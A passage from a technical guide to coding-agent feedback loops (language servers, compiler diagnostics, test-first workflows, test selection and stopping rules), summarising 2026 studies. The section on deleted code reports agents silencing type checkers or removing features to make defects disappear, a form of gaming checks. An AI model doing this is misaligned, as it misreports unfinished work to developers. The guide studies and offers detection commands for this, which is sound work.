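Precision and recall measure how good a list of calls is. *Precision* is the share of listed items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct items that are listed. An agent that reported all five lines above as calls would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.

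### Xu's experiment

Makers of tools that connect agents to language servers often claim that they save tokens, but hardly anyone had measured it. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, gave three Claude models the same tasks under four conditions:

- text search only
- a language server only
- both, with the agent free to choose
- both, with an instruction to use the server first

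In every condition the agent could also read files. Xu's main measure is *tokens to success*:

```
                      tokens used in all successful attempts
tokens to success  =  --------------------------------------
                         number of successful attempts
```

The token count includes everything the model received and produced over all its turns. The formula leaves out failed attempts, so it can make an unreliable agent look better than it is. If one attempt succeeds with 1,000 tokens and another fails after 5,000, the result is 1,000, although the developer paid for 6,000. Xu therefore always reports the success rate as well.

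In Xu's test, the agent read a bug report and named the files to change. Xu used six SWE-bench Lite issues from the Python library requests, which fetches web pages, and the agent attempted each issue three times.

| Model | Text search only | Server only | Difference | Server's share of searches when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 920 tokens | 971 tokens | +6% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 606 | 1,319 | +118% | 4% |
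| Haiku 4.5 | 11,911 | 8,799 | −26% | 6% |

The bug reports usually named the relevant function, so one or two text searches were often enough to find it. Haiku, the weakest model, took more than 13 turns per task, so it had more turns to save. Opus used only 51 more tokens with the server and Sonnet 713 more, which cost almost nothing, so the percentages make the differences look larger than they are.

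Telling Opus to use the language server first lowered its success rate from 100% (18 of 18 attempts) to 89% (16 of 18). But Opus mostly didn't follow the instruction. It made 51 text searches and only four server queries, so the drop is poor evidence that the server itself did harm.

**Listing call sites.** For each of five functions in the requests library, the agent had to list every place that calls it. With text search, Opus had a precision of 0.76, so about a quarter of the places it listed were wrong. With the language server, its precision was 1.00, but it used 19% more tokens. Recall was about the same, 0.67 with text search and 0.66 with the server. When the three models could choose between the two, they used the server for about half of their searches, but Opus's precision stayed at 0.76.

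Precision was perfect partly because Xu took the correct answers from pyright, the language server that the agent queried. Xu attributes the low recall to agents not being thorough enough, but if that were the cause, it would be an odd coincidence that all three models had exactly the same overall score with text search. The answer key may be wrong instead, because a server's list of references normally includes import statements, which aren't calls, and Xu doesn't report removing them. If they were still in the key, an agent that correctly left them out would lose recall. This would also explain why the agent scored perfectly, with either tool, on the one function used in only a single file.

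### Ambiguous names

Xu repeated the call-site task on two TypeScript projects. In remeda, whose functions have distinctive names, text search already had a precision of 1.00, and the server added nothing. In hono, a web framework, Xu deliberately picked some names that also occur in comments, strings and other functions. The last column gives the gain in F1, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

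| Function in hono | Precision with text search | Gain in F1 from the server |
|---|---|---|
| `parseAccept` | 0.07 | +0.550 |
| `html` | 0.18 | +0.265 |
| `stream` | 0.25 | +0.428 |
| `getRuntimeKey` | 0.71 | +0.150 |
| `escapeToBuffer` | 0.84 | +0.080 |
| `decodeBase64` | 1.00 | 0 |

Across the six functions, the server also saved 12% of the tokens, since the agent had fewer false matches to read through.

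The trend mostly follows from how F1 is calculated. If the server's precision is always close to 1 and recall doesn't change, the gain in F1 has to grow as the precision of text search falls. The more useful finding is that a strong model can do very badly with text search when names are ambiguous. The figure for `parseAccept` looks doubtful, though, because that name is more distinctive than `html` or `stream`. An incomplete answer key could have caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

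### Why renames went wrong

Xu also had Opus rename six functions in the requests library, each used in two to six files. A rename counted as a failure if the library no longer loaded or if the old name remained anywhere.

| Tools | Successful renames | Files read per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 100% | 4.3 |
| Server that returns positions only | 67% | 15.2 |
| Server that also returns the surrounding lines | 83% | 3.2 |

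Xu's abstract gives a much worse figure for the server that returns only positions, with three quarters of the renames failing. That figure apparently dates from before Xu fixed two problems with the server.

The original server, python-lsp-server, missed most references. It found five of the 15 uses of one function, while pyright found 14. But pyright also gave incomplete results until it had processed the files involved. It returned only the definition when asked for the references to a function. Waiting 40 seconds made no difference, but after Xu opened all the source files, it returned 14 references. A server for TypeScript had a similar problem for about its first ten seconds. Neither server warned that its list was incomplete, so an agent would have had no reason to doubt it.

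With both problems fixed, the agent still had to open files to see the code at each position. Showing two lines of code on either side of each reference reduced the reading by almost 80% and token use by 19%.

The remaining failure was a comment that mentioned the old name. A language server doesn't count a comment as a reference, so improving its list of references would not have helped. The program would still have run, and some developers would accept the outdated comment. Missing a string is more serious. If a configuration file contains `"images.resize"` and the program uses that string to look up the function, renaming the function without updating the string breaks the program.

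The samples are so small that the gap between 100% and 67% is about two renames out of six, which could easily be luck. The requests library is also small and well known, and the models probably saw it in training. The explanations are more trustworthy than the percentages because a developer can check most of them with a single query. Xu's tools also left out the protocol's own rename request, which would have saved the agent from editing each reference by hand.

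### Larger tests

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language-server tools on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their tools use pyright but return the source code of a definition, not just its position. They first gave the tools to two existing models, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, then trained their own model, SWE-Master, on examples of other models using the tools well.

| Model | Resolution rate without / with tools | Average turns without / with tools |
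|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 68.4% / 70.4% | 82.0 / 77.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.2% / 67.6% | 97.3 / 94.4 |
| SWE-Master | 61.4% / 61.0% | 111.2 / 91.7 |

The gains in the first two rows are only ten and seven tasks, which could be chance. SWE-Master solved about as many tasks as before with 23.7% fewer input tokens, mostly because it took fewer turns. But it had also received extra training, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this contributed. They didn't test the retrained model without the tools, which would have separated the two effects. The other two models took only 6% and 3% fewer turns, compared with 17.5% for SWE-Master, so the training probably mattered more than having the tools.

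In one of their examples, a method called `swap_dims` in xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays, wrongly changed the original data. The agent used definition lookups to move from method to method and found one that returned the original object instead of a copy. It fixed the bug in 57 steps, while an agent with text search failed after 91. But the second agent also ran in different software, OpenHands.

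CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, ran a test closer to Xu's call-site task. In *Why you should use Language Server Protocol (LSP) with Claude Code*, Winter (2026) describes asking for every use of three functions in the Vue framework, which has about 149,000 lines of code. The table shows the cost of each run.

| Function | Opus 4.8, text search | Opus 4.8, server | Sonnet 4.6, text search | Sonnet 4.6, server |
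|---|---|---|---|---|
| `trigger` (11 uses) | $0.39 | $0.40 | $0.23, missed 2 | $0.28 |
| `track` (20 uses) | $0.25 | $0.32 | $0.25 | $0.14 |
| `effect` (260 uses) | $0.62 | $0.50 | $0.29, missed 11 | $0.24 |

In total, using the server cost 7% less. There were too few runs for this saving to mean much, but the missed references matter because each could leave a change incomplete. The names were again ambiguous, chosen to be hard for text search. Opus found all 260 uses of `effect` with text search alone, which is another reason to doubt that a lack of thoroughness explains the low recall in Xu's experiment.

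Winter's result also depended on an instruction in CLAUDE.md to prefer the language server for finding functions and to trust its answers. Without the instruction to trust them, Claude reopened every file to check the server's list and spent more than it would have with text search.

The best evidence on cost concerns a related tool, CodeGraph, an index of a codebase that returns whole functions along with what they depend on. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, tested it on nearly 300 tasks with Claude Code and with a simpler agent running three models. CodeGraph did not clearly lower the cost in any of the eight comparisons, and in four it clearly raised the cost, by 8% to 28%. The share of tasks resolved mostly stayed the same.

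In Claude Code, CodeGraph cut repeated reading of the same code by more than 75%, but each of its replies was 8 to 17 times as long as an ordinary search result. The main model also took over exploration that Claude Code had previously given to a cheaper model. Some other agents ran CodeGraph queries on top of their usual searches. Replies can therefore be too long as well as too short, and a few lines of code around each result is probably about right.

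Agents may also leave such a tool unused. In a pilot for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents with an optional tool for tracing function calls mostly kept to text search. Lin and colleagues then wrote each function's callers and callees into the code as comments, where a text search would find them. The share of tasks in which Codex's top five guesses included every function that needed changing rose from 83.2% to 85.4%, and input tokens rose by about 10%. The gain is small, and someone has to regenerate the comments whenever the code changes.

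### When to connect a server, and how

A language server is worth connecting when agents often have to find every use of a function in a large codebase, especially if many functions share names or the agent runs on a cheaper model. It also helps when a project depends on compiled libraries. GitHub says that without a server, its Copilot agent may unpack a Java library and search the compiled files for a method's name. Text search is enough for a small project, or for bug reports that name the faulty function.

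In Claude Code, Winter's setup for TypeScript takes three commands. The first runs in the terminal and the other two in Claude Code:

```
npm install -g typescript-language-server typescript
/plugin install typescript-lsp@claude-plugins-official
/reload-plugins
```

The developer should then check that the answers are complete:

1. Pick a function with calls in several files, and have the agent list its references through the server.
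2. Compare the list with a text search for the same name. If the server returns only the definition, it hasn't finished indexing, or it needs the other files open first. Serena, a tool that connects agents to language servers, can build the index in advance.
3. If the server doesn't respond at all, check where it starts. It may not start if the TypeScript project is in a subfolder of the repository.
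4. Restart the server after switching branches or regenerating code, since its index can become outdated.

Large projects also need memory, and the Rust server commonly uses several gigabytes.

The agent also needs to know when to use the server. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) recommends explicit instructions for this, with the server for definitions and references and text search for broad patterns. In AGENTS.md, they could be:

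```
- To find every call of a function, use the language server and trust
  its list. If it returns only the definition, open the files that
  `rg` finds for that name, then ask the server again.
- After a rename, search the whole repository for the old name with
  `rg`, including comments, strings and configuration files.
- For anything else, use text search.
```

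## Feeding compiler and linter errors back to the agent

Language servers also report errors, as do compilers, linters and type checkers (which check that each function receives the kind of data it expects). These reports are called *diagnostics*. Agents can ask for them but often don't, so some agent software now runs a checker after every edit and sends the model any errors.

Suppose the developer of the photo app wants the maximum photo size to be a setting, and the agent writes this:

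```python
    longest_side = os.environ["LONGEST_SIDE"]
    saved = images.resize(photo, longest_side)
```

Python reads such settings as text, but the definition of `resize` asks for a whole number. The type checker pyright would report something like:

```
ERROR [32:34] Argument of type "str" cannot be assigned to
parameter "longest_side" of type "int" [reportArgumentType]
```

The message gives the line, the type the checker found and the type it expected. The agent can fix the code with one edit, `int(os.environ["LONGEST_SIDE"])`. Without the checker, the fault might stay hidden until someone uploads a photo.

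### What the agent software does after an edit

Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)* describes the loop in its agent software, Hermes:

1. Hermes saves the edit and checks the file's syntax, which takes microseconds.
2. If the syntax is valid, it sends the new text to a language server.
3. It compares the errors with those from before the edit and keeps only the new ones.
4. It adds these to the result of the edit, which the model reads at its next turn. If the server needs more than about 80 milliseconds, the errors go into a later result. If the model tries to finish during a check, Hermes waits up to five seconds for the answer.

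Hermes also discards any report the server produced for an earlier version of the file. Without these filters, an agent working on an old project could spend time on hundreds of warnings it didn't cause, or on errors it had already fixed.

*openJiuwen* (2026), a paper from a Huawei team, describes agent software that also ranks the errors, removes duplicates and limits how many it shows per file and in total. This is sensible because one missing import can cause an error everywhere the code uses the imported name. But the team didn't test the filter separately, so the paper doesn't show what the limits should be.

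The main reason to run the checker automatically is that models often don't run it themselves. Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* analyzed about 1.5 million conversations between Amazon staff and seven Claude models in the first half of 2026. Depending on the model, agents called the diagnostics tool in 3% to 22% of coding conversations. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) ran three mid-sized models in OpenCode on C, C++ and TypeScript tasks. Between 24% and 37% of attempts introduced a compiler error, and 30% to 74% of those attempts still had one at the end. In some of these, the agent never compiled the broken file. Stronger models probably leave fewer errors unfixed.

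How much the loop can catch depends on the language. In Kiro's data, 26.7% of the Java files that Opus 4.6 wrote had at least one error, compared with 4.0% of Python files and 1.6% of JavaScript files. JavaScript's figure is low mostly because its checkers detect few kinds of error. The figure for TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, was 8.6%.

Some errors are a normal part of a change in progress. If an agent adds a required parameter to `resize`, every existing call is wrong until the agent updates it. Requiring the agent to fix each error immediately would disrupt changes like this, so Du and colleagues' system tolerates errors outside the edited lines if they involve names that appear in those lines. A developer can do something simpler with a hook that reports errors after each edit but blocks the agent only when it tries to finish.

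### Checking code before it is finished

Even a check after every edit comes late if the edit is a whole new file. A mistake near the top can affect everything below it, and the compiler then reports many errors at once. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, instead check Rust code while the model is still writing it. Suppose, in a case modeled on their main example, that the model has got this far:

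```rust
fn summarize(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let label = &text[..4];
    text.drain(..4);
    let urgent = label.
```

Here `label` refers to the start of `text` without copying it. The next line deletes that part, so Rust forbids any later use of `label`, and the model has just used it. An ordinary compiler can't report this yet because it stops at the unfinished last line. The researchers therefore wrote a program, a *sealor*, that turns such a fragment into a complete function:

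```rust
fn summarize(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let label = &text[..4];
    text.drain(..4);
    &label;
    hole_val()
}
```

The sealor keeps the finished lines and the use of `label`, and drops the rest of the unfinished line. It then adds `hole_val()`, a placeholder that Rust accepts as a value of any type, and closes the function. The standard Rust compiler now finds the real error. The system matches the error to the original fragment, shows both to the model and restarts the writing. The model can then fix the second line by making `label` a copy.

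The sealor must not cause false alarms. If *c* is the code so far and *S*(*c*) is the sealed version, the requirement is:

```
if some continuation w makes c + w compile, then S(c) compiles
```

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved this for a small model of Rust and give informal arguments for the full language. They don't require the sealor to expose every hopeless fragment, because a later check can still catch the error. They also suppress errors that later code could resolve, such as a call to a function that the model hasn't written yet. In the median case, the system reported an error three lines after the place where the compiler would locate it, compared with 89 lines when the check waited for the whole file.

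They tested seven models on two tasks: translating C libraries into Rust, and writing small programs that need a recently changed library function. Both kinds of feedback had the same limit on the total number of retries. These are averages over all models and both tasks:

| | No compiler feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback during and after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with compiler errors | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
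| Code that passes the tests | 26% | 60% | 63% |

Most of the benefit comes from having any compiler feedback at all. Giving the feedback earlier removed more than a third of the remaining compiler errors but raised the share of code that worked by only about 3.5 percentage points. Two of the 14 combinations of model and task accounted for two thirds of that gain, and three did slightly worse. Opus 4.8 gained less than two points on either task.

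However, earlier feedback took less time than feedback after writing, adding an average of 135 seconds per task over no feedback, rather than 233. Its reports were also shorter, averaging 5.5 errors instead of 13.8. But the models followed a fixed sequence of steps and could not choose to run other tools, so a full coding agent might gain less.

Du and colleagues found similar results with a full agent. Their system checks C, C++ and TypeScript code as it is written and, after an error, restarts from the end of an earlier statement. For the weakest model, the share of changed files that compiled rose from 84.4% to 94.9%, but the resolution rate rose only from 11.2% to 12.6%. None of the three models had a statistically significant gain in resolution rate.

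### How much a message should explain

Compiler authors usually keep messages short because people skim long ones. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, tested whether this suits agents. They put a single type error into each of 60 small programs and varied how much the agent learned about it. The shortest message was little more than this:

```
typecheck failed: Int vs. Listof(Int)
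```

A longer version added where the checker detected the conflict, which in 21 of the 60 programs was not the line with the mistake. The longest version listed every expression the checker had not yet ruled out. A fourth condition gave only test failures. More detailed messages led to more repairs. Most of the trials used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters, so the effect on leading models may be smaller.

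Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, studied compiler messages about speed instead of errors. Compilers can speed up some loops by making them process several items at once, and can print a remark when they can't. An even smaller model had to rewrite such loops so that the compiler could speed them up. With remarks from the Clang compiler, its success rate rose from 0.80% to 2.68%, so it still failed nearly every time. In the abstract, they credit this 3.3-fold increase to "precise remarks", but they compared all of Clang's remarks with none, which doesn't isolate the effect of precise ones.

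The stronger evidence that precision helps comes from remarks the researchers wrote by hand. Clang's remark "unsafe dependent memory operations in loop" had raised success by at most about 6 percentage points. The researchers replaced it with remarks that named the two conflicting memory accesses and, in the example they give, suggested storing one value in a temporary variable. For two of the three kinds of conflict, success rose by up to 45 and 59 points. The example includes both a better explanation and a suggested fix, so it's unclear which helped more.

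Vague remarks sometimes led the model to break the program's logic while trying to satisfy the compiler. Deo and colleagues saw this often with one Clang remark, but don't report a rate. It can't be worked out from their success rates, because they count an attempt as a failure whether it broke the program or only failed to speed it up.

Taken together, these experiments suggest that agent software should limit the number of errors it shows but not shorten the explanation of each one.

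### When the agent deletes the code instead

An agent can also clear an error without fixing the code. In the photo app, it could add the comment `# type: ignore`, which tells the checker to skip that line, or remove the new setting. TypeScript has similar ways to bypass type checks, such as the type `any`. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) investigated them because they can make software harder to maintain.

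*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents delete the offending code. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a project rule, for example that code for stored data must not import code for web pages. Claude Code attempted each pull request five times with each of three models. In one condition, it had to review the change and fix any problems by itself. In another, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. CodeAssure also flags the removal of any file that the pull request had added, but in a third condition this check was switched off.

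The table shows how many of the 125 runs in each condition got rid of the defect by removing the feature:

| Model | Working alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Deletions were already common without the findings, so the findings didn't cause them, but findings alone didn't reliably prevent them either. When Fable worked alone, the defect was gone in 80% of cases but repaired in 45%, so checking only whether it was gone would have overstated Fable's success.

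With the findings and the deletion check, Haiku produced a real repair in 69% of runs, compared with 26% when it worked alone. Sonnet's share went up from 46% to 90%, and Fable's from 45% to 93%. These gains are probably larger than a developer should expect, because Wynter's company makes CodeAssure, the tool already had each project's rules, and agents with findings could also have a second session. The deletion counts are more useful because they apply to any checker that an agent can satisfy by removing code.

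An incomplete list of errors can also make an agent stop too early. One pull request broke four calls to a function, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without CodeAssure, it had repaired all four calls in every run. Agent software that limits how many errors it shows the model should therefore include the number left out, and run the checker again after each repair.

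Two commands help a developer to spot false repairs. They assume a Git tag called `before-repair` on the last commit before the agent started:

```
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=D before-repair
git diff before-repair | grep -E '^\+.*(type: ignore|as any)'
```

The first command lists deleted files, and the second lists new lines that silence a type checker. The comparison has to start from that commit because files the pull request added don't exist on the main branch. Neither command finds code deleted from inside a file. In 21 of Wynter's Python runs, the agent kept the file but removed the validation that the pull request had added, and CodeAssure's deletion check missed this too.

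### Well-typed code that does the wrong thing

The photo app's specification says that only the uploader may delete a photo. This function ignores that rule:

```python
def delete_photo(photo: Photo, user: User) -> None:
    storage.remove(photo.key)
    log.info("%s deleted a photo", user.name)
```

Every type is correct, so a type checker reports nothing. A linter might have flagged `user` if the function never used it, but the last line does. Only someone who knows the rule, or a test based on it, can find the fault.

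Such faults are common in code that compiles. In the C-to-Rust task, when Opus 4.8 had feedback while writing, 97.4% of its translations compiled but only 62.3% passed the tests. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) lists other faults that a compiler can miss, such as numbers that grow too large for their type, reads past the end of an array and algorithms too slow for large inputs.

In Krishnamurthi and Flatt's main experiment, by contrast, 97.9% of the programs in which the agent fixed the type error also passed every test. But those programs were correct apart from one planted mistake, so little else could be wrong once the type checker was satisfied. Passing the tests was also only evidence of a correct repair if the tests ran the faulty code. In an earlier version of the experiment, some of the planted errors were in code that no test ran, and the agents' meaningless edits satisfied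 both the type checker and the tests.

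## Telling agents to test first, and telling them which tests to run

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test before writing the code that should pass it. The photo app's `delete_photo` function, which lets anyone delete any photo, could have started from this test:

```python
def test_only_the_uploader_can_delete(anas_photo, ben):
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        delete_photo(anas_photo, ben)
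    assert storage.exists(anas_photo.key)
```

The test harness supplies a photo that Ana uploaded and a second user, Ben. The work then follows a cycle that programmers call red, green, refactor:

1. **Red.** Run the test and see it fail. It should fail because Ben could delete the photo, not because of a misspelled name in the test.
2. **Green.** Write just enough code to pass the test, in this case a check that the user is the uploader.
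3. **Refactor.** Tidy up, for example by moving the check into a function that the rest of the app can use, and run the tests again.

Test-first development seems to suit agents. They seldom correct themselves without an error message, and a failing test produces one. Writing the test first also keeps an agent from fitting the test to code it has already written. But in the experiments so far, agents told to work this way have not solved more tasks. It matters more which tests they run and whether the results can be trusted.

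Many papers use the term "test-driven" loosely. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, distinguish the full test-driven cycle from putting tests in the prompt or sending test failures back to the model. An improvement from either doesn't show that working test-first helps.

### The TDAD experiment

A change can break tests far from the edited file. Running every test after each edit is too slow in a large project, and running only the nearest ones misses some of the damage. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that tells the agent which tests a change might affect. (The name stands for Test-Driven Agentic Development.) It works as follows:

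1. TDAD parses every Python file and records its functions, classes, imports and calls.
2. It links tests to source code, mainly by name, so `test_images.py` goes with `images.py`. If several files fit, it prefers the one in the nearest folder.
3. It looks for tests connected to each source file and scores each connection.
4. It writes the results to a text file, `test_map.txt`, which lists the tests for each source file. The agent searches this file after an edit, runs the tests it finds and repairs any failures.

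The score combines a weight for the type of connection with a confidence value for the evidence:

```
score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence
```

| Connection | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the changed code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
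| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

Suppose the agent changes `resize` in `images.py`, and a test calls `upload`, which calls `resize`. This chain of calls gives the test a score of 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.658. If the test also imports `images.py`, that connection scores 0.485, and TDAD keeps the higher score. It selects up to 50 tests, highest scores first. The researchers chose the values by judgment, and because each type of connection has a roughly fixed score, the formula mostly just ranks the four types. Like a language server, TDAD misses functions that the program looks up by name while it runs.

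The main experiment used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model compressed to run on consumer hardware. The agent worked with its default prompt, with added instructions for test-driven development, or with those instructions and the map.

| | Default | Told to test first | Test first, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a patch (a proposed change) | 86 | 75 | 74 |
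| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke any test | 26 of 86 | 25 of 75 | 25 of 74 |

Alonso and colleagues emphasize the third row. By that measure, the test-first instructions made regressions more common, while the map cut them by 70% compared with the default. They suggest that the long instructions took up space the small model needed for code, and encouraged larger changes without showing which tests were at risk.

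The last row doesn't support this. In every condition, about a third of the patches broke something, so the map didn't make regressions any less likely. The conditions differ in how many tests a bad patch broke, and a few patches account for nearly all of that difference. The paper lists five tasks with severe regressions, in which a single patch broke between 80 and 352 tests. Without those five tasks, the shares of broken tests are 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.7%.

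There's little sign that the map prevented even a few disasters, though doing so would still be valuable. In four of the five tasks, the agent with the map submitted no patch at all. In the fifth, it broke 12 tests, while the agent with only the test-first instructions broke four. Alonso and colleagues think the agent held back from submitting patches when the map showed a high risk. But the agent without the map submitted almost as few patches, so the test-first instructions are a more likely cause. When a patch breaks every test for a task, the code probably no longer loads, and running any one of those tests would reveal the problem.

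The model was also far from the state of the art. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best agents solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. Leading models have much more room for instructions, and Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that test-first prompts may not cause the same harm with them.

A follow-up used OpenCode and another small model to compare an agent given the map and a short set of instructions with one given neither. The agent with this help solved eight of 25 tasks (32%), and the other solved six (24%). The agent with help solved four tasks that the other didn't, but failed two that the other solved. If the help made no difference, six such tasks would split at least this unevenly about two thirds of the time.

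The paper claims that TDAD improved itself in an automated loop. Claude Code made one change at a time to the tool, and a program kept the changes that didn't lower the number of tasks solved. Over 15 rounds, the reported resolution rate rose from 12% to 60%. But each round used ten tasks, and a score on ten tasks can't be 12%. The starting figures, 12% of tasks solved and 28% with a patch, fit a set of 25, so the paper seems to compare three tasks out of 25 with six out of ten. The loop also chose its best version by its score on the same ten tasks, which favors lucky runs. On the 25 other tasks in the follow-up, the resolution rate with the improved tool was 32%.

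### Does it matter when the agent writes the test?

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), a study at Google, better isolates the effect of the order of work. The researchers tested an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro on 120 real bugs from Google's code, with 20 attempts at each. The agent always had to deliver both a fix and a test that reproduced the bug. The researchers told it to write the test first, told it to write the fix first, or left the order open.

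The agent edited a test first in 79% of attempts when told to, compared with 25% when it could choose. But the fix passed the developers' own test in 17% of patches when the agent was told to start with the test, and in 18% when it was told to start with the fix or could choose. The agent fixed slightly more bugs at least once in 20 attempts when it could choose. Working test-first also took more steps.

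Asking agents to write new tests may not help them solve more tasks either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to four models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 normally created a test file in only 2.4% of tasks. When told to create one, it nearly always did, but it used 20% more output tokens and solved the same number of tasks, 359 of 500. When told not to create test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 304 tasks instead of 317. That drop isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, so the tests may have helped a little.

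Asking for a test with each fix is still worthwhile because the test stays in the project and can catch the bug if it returns. Developers who reviewed the agent's fixes at Google strongly preferred those that came with a test.

### Wrong tests can be worse than none

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, measured how much the quality of the tests matters. They separate writing the test from repairing the code:

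1. A test agent reads the bug report and the unrepaired code, and writes a test without seeing any fix.
2. A program runs the test on the unrepaired code. The test must run properly and fail. The test agent has five chances to produce one that does.
3. A repair agent writes a first fix. The program runs the test on it and returns the result.
4. If the test fails, the repair agent can revise the fix up to five times, but can't change the test. As soon as the test passes, the program submits the fix.

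In one Django task, a function had to reject a value of the wrong type. The first fix checked the type only inside `if real_apps:`. Python treats an empty list as false, so the function skipped the check and accepted the list. The test agent had written a test with an empty list. When that test failed, the repair agent changed the line to `if real_apps is not None:`. If one agent had written both the fix and the test, it could easily have overlooked the empty list in both.

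The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified for the same repair agent, running the small model Qwen3.5-35B, with tests from different sources. A test is valid if it fails before the developers' real fix and passes after it.

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
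| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model did more harm than good. A test that expects the wrong behavior fails on the original code, so it is accepted, but it also fails on a correct fix. The repair agent may then revise that fix until it is wrong.

Some of the gain from good tests might come from extra attempts, because only the agents with tests could revise their work. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because the agent with Qwen's tests could also revise its work and did worse. The last row is only a reference point, because developers don't have the judging tests for a new bug, and an agent that receives them can fit its code to them.

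Stronger models benefited too. When GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the tests and repaired the code, its score rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro the gain was only 0.7 points, while using the benchmark's own tests raised the score by 11.8 points. Tao and colleagues suspect that one generated test, aimed at a single behavior, covers too little of a larger task.

Wrong results can also come from whatever runs the test. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, had agents build 20 web applications. A second language model acted as the tester: it opened each application in a browser, clicked through it and reported failures to the agent. The agent worked on one feature at a time, built the whole application before testing, or decided for itself when to test. These are the average scores, with half credit for a partly passed test:

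| Builder | Tester | No test loop | Feature by feature | Whole application | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

Qwen3.5 was a decent builder but a poor tester. It would see a button, issue an invalid command to click it, and report that the application was broken. One such mistake used up all five rounds of repair. With Qwen3.5 as the tester, 56% of test runs ended in a reported failure, and 48% of previously passing features later failed. With Sonnet as the tester, the figures were 21% and 15%.

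The improvement from changing testers may be somewhat overstated. Sonnet also gave the final scores, so it may have repeated mistakes it made as a tester. With only 20 applications, just one of the three gains over Qwen3.5 without a loop was statistically significant.

In a check on small sample applications, the tester caught all the planted faults but wrongly failed a quarter of the tests on working applications. Such false alarms lead to unnecessary repairs, which the study's own Qwen3.5 results show can damage working code. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call the false alarms "conservative but safe", because an unnecessary repair is their only consequence.

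### When to stop

Even with sound feedback, more rounds don't always help. When MiniMax M3 built whole web applications, its average score peaked in the third of five rounds, and 14 of the 20 applications got worse from one round to the next at least once.

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, looked for the same problem in bug fixing. They saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. The *termination lag* is the number of steps the agent takes after its code first passes. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, typically had a correct fix by step 9 and continued for ten more steps.

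Across the models and benchmarks examined most closely, 35% to 60% of the steps in the median successful run came after the first correct fix. Agents used about half or more of these later steps to run tests and other checks, and most of the rest to read more code. In 38% to 82% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent's first edit was already correct. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version. In up to 31%, it broke the fix and then repaired it.

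Some of these extra steps are useful, because the agent can't see the benchmark's tests and has to check its fix itself. It may also improve something that those tests don't cover. Stopping sooner is also risky, since agents often submit incorrect work. The figures are therefore the most that even a perfect stopping rule could save. The broken fixes are easier to prevent, because a developer can have the agent keep each version that passes and return to it if a later one fails.

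### Setting up the loop

A good test loop needs tests that are relevant to the change, results that the agent can trust, and a rule for stopping. For the photo app, whose full test suite takes 25 minutes, the instruction file could say:

```
- After you change a file in `photos/`, run the tests that
  `test_map.txt` lists for it.
- When you fix a bug, add a test that fails because of the bug.
  Once it does, don't change the test. If you come to think it
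  is wrong, stop and explain why.
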